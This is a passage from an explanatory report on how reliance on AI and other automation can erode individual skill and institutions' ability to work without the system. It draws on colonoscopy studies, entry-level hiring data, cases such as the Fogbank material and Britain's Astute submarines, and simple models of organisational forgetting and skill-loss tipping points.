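The experienced Norwegian doctors may have relied on the AI too little to lose much skill. It did not raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced doctors may have been averse to using it. For the less experienced doctors, the bigger problem is that improvement from extra practice could have hidden a loss of skill. On average, their colonoscopies in the last phase took place 17 months later than those in the first. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the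 last phase.

Okumura and colleagues ran a larger study in Japan and, like Budzyń and colleagues, measured unaided detection while AI was still in use. They followed 53 doctors over three years, with 4,712 colonoscopies done either with or without AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve without AI, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. This is evidence against a general decline, though Pedersen and colleagues warn that three years of ordinary learning could have masked some deskilling.

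The evidence so far leans against a large, lasting loss, but three studies with such different designs cannot settle the question. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the findings on deskilling inconsistent. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched across medicine and cited only the Polish study as direct evidence that doctors' unaided performance fell after they used AI routinely.

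### Beginners who improved with AI

In a small Polish study, doctors who had trained with AI later performed better without it than doctors who had trained without AI. This is surprising if AI makes experienced doctors less attentive, because one might expect trainees to be affected even more. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) followed six doctors who had each done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, three with AI and three without. They examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI.

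The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for those trained without it. They also found more sessile lesions, which lie flat against the bowel wall and are hard to see (12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%). They seemed to take about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though the researchers lacked withdrawal times for 38% of the procedures. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught the doctors to inspect the bowel more carefully.

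The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only three doctors on each side, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to a kind of training, so it is less reliable than it looks. One unusually gifted or careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of the difference. The result shows that doctors can train with AI and still perform well without it, but not that AI training made them better.

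Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found similar evidence in a far larger group of customer-support agents, who kept some of their gains from AI when it was down. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that these gains were largest among less experienced agents, so the result mostly concerns people who still had a lot to learn. It provides much less evidence about whether the best agents, who had fewer good habits to pick up from the software, lost any of their own skill.

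Even with AI's help, trainees had to steer the camera and judge each highlighted spot, and support agents had to decide what to send. Shen and Tamkin's engineers could hand the whole task to AI, and those who did learned little. This may explain much of the difference between the results, although no one has compared the two ways of using AI in the same profession.

### Established skill, and whether it comes back

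The Polish colonoscopy result is the only direct sign in these studies that using AI made professionals worse at work they could already do without it. The result has several other plausible explanations, so it doesn't prove that AI deskills experts. The studies don't establish that experts are safe from skill loss either, because the doctors in them had either used AI for a limited period or continued to do many colonoscopies without it.

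The doctors' AI also took over only a small part of the job. A doctor using a detection system still examines the bowel every time, whereas a developer can have an AI agent write an entire program. Developers who work that way for years are likely to lose much more practice than the doctors did, but nobody has yet tested their unaided skills before and after. METR's experience suggests that it may soon be hard to find enough developers willing to be tested.

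None of these researchers measured recovery. Pedersen and colleagues came closest by recording detection after AI was removed, but they had not observed an earlier decline, and they reported an average for the final phase, which could hide a brief dip at the start. Budzyń and colleagues observed a decline, but their data end in March 2022, about three months after the Polish centres started using AI. If the centres had then switched AI off permanently and tracked their adenoma detection rate weekly, a return to 28% within days would have pointed to a lapse in attention, whereas a recovery that took months of practice would have pointed to lost skill and given hospitals a first estimate of how long rebuilding it takes.

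## People who never learn the skill, and the retirement of those who did

Deskilling happens to individuals, but a profession can lose a skill even if none of its members gets worse at it. This happens through never-skilling, in which newcomers do not learn the skill, so fewer people have it each time a skilled member retires.

Retraining also takes longer as newcomers replace people who once had the skill, because newcomers have to learn it from scratch rather than relearn it. At the insurer described earlier, the average retraining time rises from 10 hours per clerk to 25 once newcomers make up half the staff, and to 40 when the last of the older clerks leaves, even if no clerk forgets anything more.

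Newcomers may not notice what they are missing. Tsim and colleagues describe a second-year resident who had a flawless AI-written note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. They also cite a study in which at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated their own performance with simulated patients. They argue that never-skilling happens one task at a time, as learners decide whether to use AI, so a policy covering a whole year group will miss much of it. They propose that trainees sort tasks by how much AI should do and learn some only from human experts, but they have not yet tested this.

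### How fast a profession loses its trained members

Suppose a profession stays the same size, a fraction *a* of its members leaves each year, and newcomers who never learned the skill fill every vacancy. After *t* years, the share of members who trained before AI is

*p* = (1 − *a*)ᵗ,

and it halves every ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *a*) years. With 5% annual turnover that takes about 13.5 years, and with 10% about 6.6.

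| Years since training stopped | Share still trained, 5% turnover | Share still trained, 10% turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% |
| 30 | 21% | 4% |

The formula assumes that veterans and newcomers are equally likely to leave. If newcomers quit more often, the trained share falls more slowly. If people leave mainly by retiring, it can fall faster. For example, if everyone works for exactly 20 years and starting dates are evenly spread, turnover is still 5% a year, but the trained share halves in 10 years and reaches zero in 20. The table would put the trained share at 36% after 20 years.

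Training even a minority of newcomers makes a large difference. If a quarter of them learn the skill, the trained share takes about 21 years to halve at 5% annual turnover, and it never falls below 25%. A profession that keeps a small training programme therefore always has some teachers, although the formula counts anyone who once learned the skill, even veterans who are badly out of practice.

### How long rebuilding takes

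Suppose that 20 experts remain and the profession needs 500. Each expert can train two people every five years, who then teach at the same rate. The number of experts triples every five years, from 20 to 60, then 180, then 540, so it passes 500 after about 15 years. Starting with 10 experts adds about three years if courses are staggered so that growth is smooth. If everyone trains in fixed five-year rounds, 10 experts become only 270 after 15 years, and the profession has to wait another five years for the next round to finish.

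These figures are optimistic because they assume that nobody retires or drops out, there are enough cases to practise on, and people can teach as soon as they finish training. If 5% of the experts leave each year, reaching 500 takes about 19 years. If instead nobody leaves but new experts need five years of experience before they can teach, it takes 20 to 25 years.

If a profession puts off rebuilding the skill, the time it needs to do so could rise slowly for years and then jump. In this model, at 5% turnover, a one-year delay means losing one expert in 20, which adds only about 12 weeks. But where everyone retires after 20 years, the last expert eventually leaves, and the profession then has to work out the skill again from books and recordings.

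### Open aneurysm surgery after stents

Surgery provides an example from before AI. An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a swelling in the body's main artery that can burst. Surgeons used to repair it by opening the abdomen and sewing in an artificial section of artery. From around 2000 they increasingly threaded a stent graft (a fabric tube on a metal frame) up from the groin instead, which is much easier on the patient.

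Dua and colleagues reported in *Predicted shortfall in open aneurysm experience for vascular surgery trainees* (2014) that open aneurysm repairs in the United States fell by about three-quarters between 2000 and 2010, and projected that a trainee finishing in 2020 would have done only about five. Surgeons trained on the open operation still knew how to do it, but their successors were getting far less practice.

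Surgeons still need the open operation for patients whose arteries do not suit a stent graft, and sometimes to remove a graft that has failed. These cases tend to be difficult, so the cases trainees learn on are harder as well as fewer. Five operations is a projection, though, and a count of operations is only a rough guide to skill. A trainee who does five under close supervision, after practising on a simulator, may be better prepared than one would expect from the count alone.

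### Entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI

Most office jobs have no record like a surgeon's case log, but economists can at least measure whether firms are still employing beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, and divides them into five groups.

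Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025, and older workers show no comparable gap. According to a dashboard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated in October 2026, the decline among young workers has deepened, with faint signs of a similar pattern up to age 34.

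The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. It was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, and complements tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice and mentoring. If so, firms may be cutting the junior jobs where people gain the knowledge AI cannot yet supply. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the link between codified knowledge and slower hiring loses statistical significance once the researchers account for education.

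### Interest rates, remote work and education

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates for most of the decline. They found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, then fell roughly in parallel for junior and senior positions. The Federal Reserve began raising rates that March, and ChatGPT did not appear until November.

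They also point out that a general hiring freeze can look like one aimed at beginners. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires nobody for a year, the 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one replaces them, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

Interest rates probably explain some of the early decline in young workers' employment, but not most of the gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed this. Their measure of sensitivity is imperfect because it predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries,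 but the gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by L. C. Tucker, finds from government records that early-career employment in the most exposed industries fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, and attributes at most a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

The critics have a stronger point about timing. In a February reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that when they account for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall.

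Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia up to 2025. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home (a correlation of 0.77). When Lambert and Schindler analysed AI and remote work separately, high exposure to each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

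Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The disagreement may therefore come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used résumés and online advertisements. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, estimates that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. Managers find it harder to train and mentor people remotely, so firms may prefer to hire people who already know the job.

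The 18-point decline shrinks to nine points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation. AI might cause the difference by replacing what graduates learn at university, or graduates might be struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. AI is also unlikely to explain the whole decline, because employment has fallen at least as much among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI (Tedeschi, 2026, *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*).

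National surveys show a weaker pattern than the payroll records. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI was 13 percentage points in the ADP payroll data but only two in the American Community Survey. Within professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points, so the payroll result is more believable for those industries than for the whole economy. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

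AI is probably one cause of the decline in entry-level hiring, since the gap has kept growing and is largest where AI automates work. It is still unclear how much of the decline AI explains.

### What fewer beginners would mean for a profession

Even if AI caused the whole decline, firms are still hiring many beginners. Suppose a profession permanently took on a fifth fewer newcomers each year than it now needs to maintain its size, and trained them as well as before. If 5% of its members left each year, it would have 10% fewer trained members after about 13.5 years and would eventually settle at 20% fewer. That could cause a painful shortage, but the profession would keep most of its teachers.

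A profession that hired fewer beginners would be in more danger of losing its skills if those it did hire learned little, and employment data cannot detect this. Payroll records do not distinguish a junior developer who has AI write all her code from one who writes her own, but in Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who had AI write all their code learned much less about a library that was new to them.

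Individual firms have limited reason to hire and train inexperienced workers. Lambert and Schindler cite a field experiment by Amanda Pallais in which hiring such workers revealed to other employers how able they were. Those employers could then compete for the good ones, so the firm that took the risk did not get the full benefit. A firm can also hire experienced people from its rivals, but this stops working when too few firms train anyone.

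Remote work would shrink the supply of trained people just as AI would, but it might be easier to deal with. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which engineers received 18% more feedback when they sat near their teammates. If distance is the main obstacle, firms could bring juniors and their mentors into the office more often. If AI were the main cause, they would have to pay beginners to do work that software could do more cheaply.

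### Whether AI tutoring could shorten training

AI might also help to rebuild a skill. In the earlier example, 20 experts each trained two people every five years, and it took about 15 years to reach 500 experts. If an AI tutor took over enough of the routine teaching for each expert to train four people, the number of experts would grow fivefold every five years and reach 500 in ten years. A tutor that also shortened the training would save more time.

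Some evidence suggests that people can learn a skill while using AI. Customer-support agents kept part of their gains when their AI system was down, and the few Polish doctors who trained with AI went on to do well without it. But Turkish students who practised with GPT Tutor did no better in their unaided exam than those who practised with notes and textbooks. None of these studies measured whether AI lets people reach a professional standard sooner.

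A training programme could test whether AI tutoring helps beginners learn faster by randomly assigning them to AI tutoring or its usual teaching, and recording how long each person takes to reach the same unaided standard. The test should use unfamiliar cases, since trainees might otherwise repeat answers the tutor had given them. The results should include people who drop out, because a course can look fast if only the quickest finish it. Researchers would also need to count the hours that experts spend teaching, to see whether each expert could train more people. Retesting everyone six months later would show whether the faster learners had kept the skill.

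The calculation for rebuilding a skill also depends on new experts becoming teachers, so a full trial would follow the people they train. Someone who learned from an AI tutor might do the job well but be poor at explaining it or spotting a beginner's mistakes.

AI tutoring is likely to help most with knowledge that can be written down, and less where trainees need patients, equipment or a supervisor watching their hands. An AI tutor could explain an open aneurysm repair very well, but the trainee would still need patients to operate on. Tutoring also depends on AI being available. A profession planning a return to unaided work over ten years could use AI tutors throughout, but one that suddenly lost access to AI would have only its remaining experts to teach trainees.

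## How institutions lose the ability to work without a system

Institutions can be unable to work without their software even when the profession they hire from has plenty of skilled members. The warehouse described earlier had clerks who knew how to count stock by hand, but it had too few of them and had thrown out the forms, and retraining would not have solved either problem.

### The parts of institutional capacity

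To work without a system, an institution needs skilled people, written procedures, working manual equipment, data that staff can reach, and legal authority to do the work the old way. It also needs enough throughput, which is the number of cases the whole manual process can handle in a given time.

Losing any one of these can make the others useless. The benefits office in the earlier example normally decides 1,000 claims a week with AI, and its caseworkers could decide 150 by hand. If the failure also locks the claimants' files, and clerks can recover only 60 a week from backups, the office can decide only 60 claims a week. If a supervisor must also countersign each manual decision, and the only authorised supervisor has time for 40, the office can decide only 40. It can't pay any claims if each payment needs a reference number that the software issues.

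When every case needs every part, the scarcest part sets the limit. If part *i* could support *c*ᵢ cases a week and the institution normally handles *D*, then

fallback capacity = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …) / *D*.

With one supervisor, the office has a fallback capacity of 4%, although a withdrawal test of its caseworkers alone would give a figure of 15%. Training the caseworkers further would not raise this capacity until the office authorised more supervisors.

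How long an institution takes to rebuild a lost ability depends on whether it can make the repairs at the same time. An office that needs six months to write new procedures and two years to retrain its caseworkers will take two years if it can do both at once, but two and a half if the training has to wait for the procedures.

A short outage can also cause delays long after the system returns. The office's two-week outage left 1,700 claims undecided. If the office can decide 1,100 claims a week once the AI is back, and 1,000 new ones arrive each week, the backlog shrinks by 100 a week and takes 17 weeks to clear.

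### A warhead material that the US had to relearn how to make

An American weapons programme lost its records and plant for making Fogbank, a material in the W76 nuclear warhead for the navy's Trident missiles, before it needed to make more. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, needed new Fogbank to refurbish the W76. In 2009, GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that NNSA had spent $69 million on Fogbank production problems and that the first refurbished warhead had been delayed by a year, to September 2008.

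domain-b's *US forgets how to manufacture Trident missile warhead component* (2009) gives the auditors' explanation. The agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank, since it had written down little about the method it used in the 1980s. It also had to set up a new plant in Tennessee, having lost the old one to demolition in the 1990s.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the audit found bad management, and disputes that the delay revealed a lack of expertise. Both explanations can be true, because the NNSA had lost the knowledge and had also failed to follow its own plan for dealing with Fogbank, which it had recognised as a risk. Better managers might have closed the same gap in knowledge sooner. The loss was reversible in practice, since the navy could tolerate a year's delay and the government could afford $69 million.

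### How fast organisations forget

Economists have tried to measure how quickly a factory loses what it has learned. Factories usually need fewer hours per unit as they gain experience, a pattern called the learning curve:

*L* = *A* × *E*⁻ᵇ

Here *L* is the labour needed for the next unit, *E* is experience, *A* is the labour needed for the first unit, and *b* sets how fast labour falls as experience grows. Aircraft engineers have traditionally assumed that labour falls by 20% each time experience doubles, which makes *b* about 0.32. In the simplest version, experience is the total number of units the factory has made, so it can never decline.

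Organisational forgetting is the hypothesis that experience does decline unless the factory keeps producing. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple found support for it in American shipyards of the Second World War. In their version of the model, a factory keeps a share *δ* of its experience each month and adds the units it has just made, *q*:

*E*ₜ = *δE*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₁

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* applies this model to the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Direct labour fell to 226,000 hours for the 112th plane, about a sixth of what the first had taken. It then rose again, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain. Lockheed had repeatedly laid people off and hired others because its output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year.

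Adding forgetting to the ordinary learning curve removed more than three-quarters of its error. When Benkard also accounted for a shorter version of the plane, to which only about 70% of existing experience carried over, the best estimate was that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next. At that rate, it would have had 61% left after a year without production.

An organisation can forget in this sense even if none of its workers forget anything. Lockheed often could not rehire the people it had laid off. Union rules also gave senior workers a claim on better jobs, so filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

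In the model, experience at a constant output settles at *q* / (1 − *δ*), which is 25 months' worth of output when *δ* is 0.96. An institution that cut its manual cases to a tenth would therefore end up with a tenth of its former experience, however many cases it had handled in the past. Benkard estimated that labour fell by 35% to 40% for each doubling of experience. At those rates, each manual case would eventually take four to five and a half times as many hours as before. These figures only illustrate how the model works, because Benkard's estimates come from aircraft assembly rather than office work.

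Economists disagree widely about how fast organisations forget. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post by kingcnut, quotes a summary by Hidalgo that puts the wartime estimate at 15% to 25% a month and a later correction by Peter Thompson at 3% to 6%. But in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) uses records from the National Archives, accounts for changes in what the shipyards were building, and concludes that the rate was much lower than earlier estimates and "may well be zero".

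| Estimate | Experience lost each month | Experience left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, wartime ships (as Hidalgo reports it) | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Benkard, L-1011 airliners | 4% | 61% |
| Thompson, wartime ships (as Hidalgo reports it) | 3–6% | 48–69% |
| Thompson, wartime ships (lowest possibility in the abstract) | 0% | 100% |

Benkard's aircraft estimate has critics too. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. They found that costs for both the L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. Parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for spare parts from unfinished planes explained most of the longer increases in MD-80 costs. They had no direct data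 on parts shortages for the L-1011 and used a substitute measure, so their case against Benkard's estimate is weaker than their case about the MD-80.

The highest estimates now look doubtful, and even 4% a month may be too high. But a strike is a weak test of what happens after years without practice. Strikes usually end within months, and during these ones supervisors and managers worked on the production line, which kept some of the knowledge in use. The wartime shipyards also kept building ships throughout. None of these estimates comes from an institution that stopped doing a task by hand for a decade.

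### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Better records would have helped with Fogbank, but some knowledge is hard to record. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is knowledge that people have not put fully into words and perhaps cannot. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons design depends on it. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the weapons, even if it had the documents.

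MacKenzie's fuller account, in *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. The laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a design would behave, but designers still had to judge when to trust the results. A new designer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee tried to write a classified textbook on the craft but gave up. By one estimate, the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s.

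Factory workers had knowledge of this kind too. For one step in preparing metal surfaces, engineers tried several instruments and found none as good as a person watching for a change in the shine. When a component arrived with a scratch, the factory sent a report asking a designer at the laboratory to judge whether it mattered. Designers at one laboratory handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system.

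The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb suggests that even good documents may save little time. Soviet scientists set out to copy the American design from a detailed description supplied by a spy, Klaus Fuchs, but they still needed four years, slightly longer than the original American project. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, said they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. However, they also had to create an entire nuclear industry, so missing tacit knowledge alone does not explain the four years.

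However, several countries developed nuclear weapons with little personal help from earlier programmes, and their first tests all seem to have worked. MacKenzie accepts that later teams benefit from knowing how hard the task is, that they can use skills from civilian nuclear power, and that simpler designs may need less judgement. The American designers also had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, because many were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing.

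It is risky for an institution to rely on written instructions as its backup for an AI system, because they leave out tacit knowledge. A binder of instructions may be enough for an experienced caseworker, who knows which claims look odd and whom to call about them, but of little use to someone who has only ever approved an AI's drafts. An institution could test this by giving the binder to a recent recruit and watching her decide some claims without the AI.

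### What it cost Britain to build submarines again

Britain's Astute submarines show how hard it can be to rebuild a capacity after a gap. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) describes a concentrated industry in which a single shipyard, at Barrow-in-Furness, designs and builds all of the country's nuclear submarines, and many suppliers are the only source of what they make.

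RAND, an American research institute, examined the Astute submarine programme for the Ministry of Defence in 2011. Work on the Astute began almost 20 years after the previous class was designed, and by then employment at the yard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard had kept some people busy with surface ships, but these are much simpler than nuclear submarines. The designers had planned to reuse parts from older submarines, but found that most were no longer available and that many approved suppliers had left the business.

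The ministry had also lost people who could have spotted the trouble. It cut its team at the shipyard from 50 to four, because it had decided to leave more of the responsibility to the contractor. The £2.4 billion contract dates from March 1997, but the scale of the problems emerged only in August 2002, when the programme was more than three years late.

In 2003 the ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of its designers and managers, roughly a dozen of them in Barrow, set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard newer construction methods. By 2009 the expected cost was £1.35 billion (53%) above the original contract price, and the first boat was 57 months late. It entered the Royal Navy in August 2010, more than 13 years after the contract.

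Lost skill accounts for only part of that overrun. The original price was unrealistically low, and the shipyard changed owners three times in less than five years. The ministry gave the contractor responsibilities it was not ready for. New design software was expected to save labour but added to the cost. More experienced people would have reduced some of these problems, so nobody can say exactly how much of the £1.35 billion was due to lost skill.

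Barrow's craftsmen were used to sparse drawings and relied on tacit knowledge from long experience to work out how to build what the drawings showed. The new software produced detailed instructions that conflicted with their habits, which caused confusion and delay. The yard also had not tested the first submarine of a new class for about 17 years, and it underestimated how hard the testing would be.

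Britain could reverse the loss because its older submarines were still in service, which gave it time, and an ally that had kept the skill helped. A country with neither advantage might have found the same loss irreversible in practice. Rebuilding the skill did not make later boats quick to produce. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the sixth, HMS Agamemnon, took more than 13 years to build, the longest of any Royal Navy submarine, though a slow build can have other causes, such as the yard's other commitments.

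The US Navy faced a similar gap and asked whether keeping its submarine designers would be cheaper than letting them go and rebuilding later. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, found that keeping them would cost less. If the next design started in 2014 and took 15 years, the cheapest plan would be to keep at least 800 designers and engineers at Electric Boat and about 1,050 at the other yard, Newport News.

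Those designers could keep busy by improving the existing submarine or drawing up new ones that nobody would build, but Schank and colleagues doubted that this would preserve their skills as effectively as designing a submarine that would be built. They preferred to start the next design five years early and spread it over 20 years, which would largely eliminate the gap. An institution that relies on AI can similarly choose between staging exercises and leaving some real cases to people.

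### Sudden returns to manual work

Shipyards lose capacity over years, but an outage or a cyberattack tests an institution's fallback capacity within hours. In three cases involving ordinary software, a different part of that fallback capacity ran out each time.

On 28 August 2023, software that processes flight plans for British air traffic control received a plan containing two places with the same code name. It could not resolve the conflict and shut down, as did the backup, which ran the same software. Staff could enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with several hundred for the automatic system. Controllers could not safely accept more flights than the staff could enter, even though they had working radar and had not lost the skill to guide aircraft.

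The system held about four hours of stored flight data, so engineers had about four hours (*W*) to fix the fault before controllers had to depend entirely on manual entry. They needed about six hours (*R*). Air traffic control therefore restricted flights, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, went back to manual work in March 2019 after criminals encrypted its computers and demanded a ransom. Its smelters kept running with more manual control. The business that shapes aluminium into products for customers struggled more, because its plants could not connect to their production systems. Within days it was running at about half its normal output. Most of it reached 70% to 80% the following week, but the unit making building products was still almost at a standstill. Journalists credited older workers who remembered the paper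 methods, some of whom came back from retirement.

Hospitals have had to return to paper after ransomware attacks. The health researchers Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that American hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack, and that numbers recovered within about three weeks. That suggests hospitals can treat around 80% of their usual patients without their computer systems, but departments that depend heavily on records can fall below that average. When the University of Vermont's hospital lost its electronic records for about a month in 2020, staff had to reconstruct chemotherapy plans partly from memory and turned many cancer patients away.

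| Case | Work done without the system | Length of the disruption | Who knew the manual method | What ran short first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British air traffic control | About 60 flight plans an hour, against several hundred | About six hours, then days of delays | Staff on duty | Throughput |
| Norsk Hydro's products business | About half of normal output within days | Weeks | Older workers, some of them retired | Production data |
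| American hospitals | About 80% of normal patient numbers in the first week | About three weeks | Clinicians who had used paper records | Patient records |

The percentages are not directly comparable. A hospital that treats 80% of its usual patients using paper records may treat them more slowly and less safely, whereas an entered flight plan is as good as any other. Hospitals can also send patients elsewhere, so a fall in numbers partly reflects diverted ambulances. But forgotten skill did not seem to be the first shortage in any of the three cases, so a programme that tested only individual workers would have missed the main weakness in each.

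### What changes when the missing system is AI

Reports of AI outages are most useful when they record how much work people completed as well as how long the service was down. One such record covers the customer-support agents discussed earlier, who kept some of their gains during outages. But their AI only suggested replies, and they still had their other tools.

Janet Rafner, a management researcher at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling can erode "the capacity of organizations" as well as individual expertise. She and Jacob Sherson want organisations to track how their people develop, using measures such as employees' confidence in using AI and whether they feel safe speaking up. These could help managers, but they are poor measures of whether an organisation could work without AI. An employee can be confident with AI and unable to do the job without it, and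 the Turkish students who used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less.

AI outages could be easier to manage than the cyberattacks in some ways. The attackers locked up records as well as software, whereas an office that loses its AI model may still have its files, telephones and payment system. It may also be able to switch to another supplier's model within hours, while a shipyard cannot be replaced that quickly. Switching would not help if both models depended on the same data centre or shared a fault, as the two flight-plan systems did.

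Losing an AI system could, in some ways, leave an institution worse off than losing a records system. Hospital record systems mostly store and move information, so doctors who lost them were still practised at making diagnoses. An AI that drafts decisions takes over some of the judgement, so when it fails, staff may lack some of the skill they need as well as the records.

AI can also reduce fallback capacity through staffing, even if no one loses skill. Suppose AI lets each caseworker decide *k* times as many claims as she could alone, and the office keeps just enough caseworkers to meet demand with it. Without AI, they can decide at most 1/*k* of the claims, or 25% if *k* is 4. If each caseworker also decides 20% fewer claims by hand than she used to, that falls to 20%.

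In this example, job cuts remove 75 percentage points of fallback capacity and lost skill removes five. The office could reverse most of the loss by rehiring its former caseworkers, who would need little retraining if they returned within a year. After ten years, many would have retired or found other work, and the office would have to train newcomers instead.

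## When decline feeds itself: models of tipping points and return

Skill loss can speed itself up. If people who have got worse at a task hand more of it to AI, they practise less and get even worse. Several mathematical models from 2026 examine whether this loop could end in a sudden collapse, and whether people would recover if the AI disappeared or became less attractive.

Suppose translating a page by hand costs a firm $20 when its translators are in practice and $50 when they are out of practice. AI translation costs $30 a page, so the firm works by hand. The price of AI then drops to $15 for two years, so the firm switches to AI and its translators fall out of practice. When the price returns to $30, the firm keeps using AI because translating by hand would now cost $50.

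This is hysteresis, because the price has returned to its old level but the firm has not returned to working by hand. The firm is also bistable at $30, meaning it has two stable states under the same conditions. Its translators can be skilled and work by hand, or be out of practice and rely on AI, depending on what happened earlier. The tipping point is $20 for adopting AI and $50 for giving it up.

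The translators could still recover their skill. If the firm paid the extra cost for long enough, they would get back into practice and a page would again cost $20. But the firm has no reason to start retraining them, so it stays with AI.

### A threshold near 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, track two quantities in a population. Capability, *H*, is people's unaided performance as a share of full competence. Delegation, *D*, is the share of tasks they hand to AI. Capability changes at the rate

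d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first term is learning, which happens at a speed set by *α*. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves (1 − *D*). They learn faster when they already know something (*H* + *ε*) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − *H*). The small number *ε*, usually 0.01, lets someone with no capability start learning. The second term is forgetting, which happens at a speed set by *β* and increases with delegation.

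Delegation changes at the rate

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[*γ*(*K* − *H*) + *δD*]

where *K* is the AI's capability as a share of expert human performance. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (*K* − *H*) and when others are delegating (*δD*). As they delegate more, their capability falls, the AI's advantage grows, and they have more reason to delegate.

The population is bistable whenever *K* is below 1. Suppose *K* is 0.85 and the other parameters have their baseline values (*α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.03, *γ* = *δ* = 0.5). If people initially have 97% of full capability and delegate 2% of their tasks, they outperform the AI, delegate less and less, and approach full capability. If they initially have 80% and delegate 10%, they end up delegating everything and lose almost all their capability.

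To look for a threshold, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation, and repeated this 50 times for each of 50 values of *K*. Average capability at the end was above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80. It was 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, 0.16 when *K* was 0.90, and 0.05 when *K* was 0.95. The decline was steepest when *K* was around 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. Changing the model's other parameters moved the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92.

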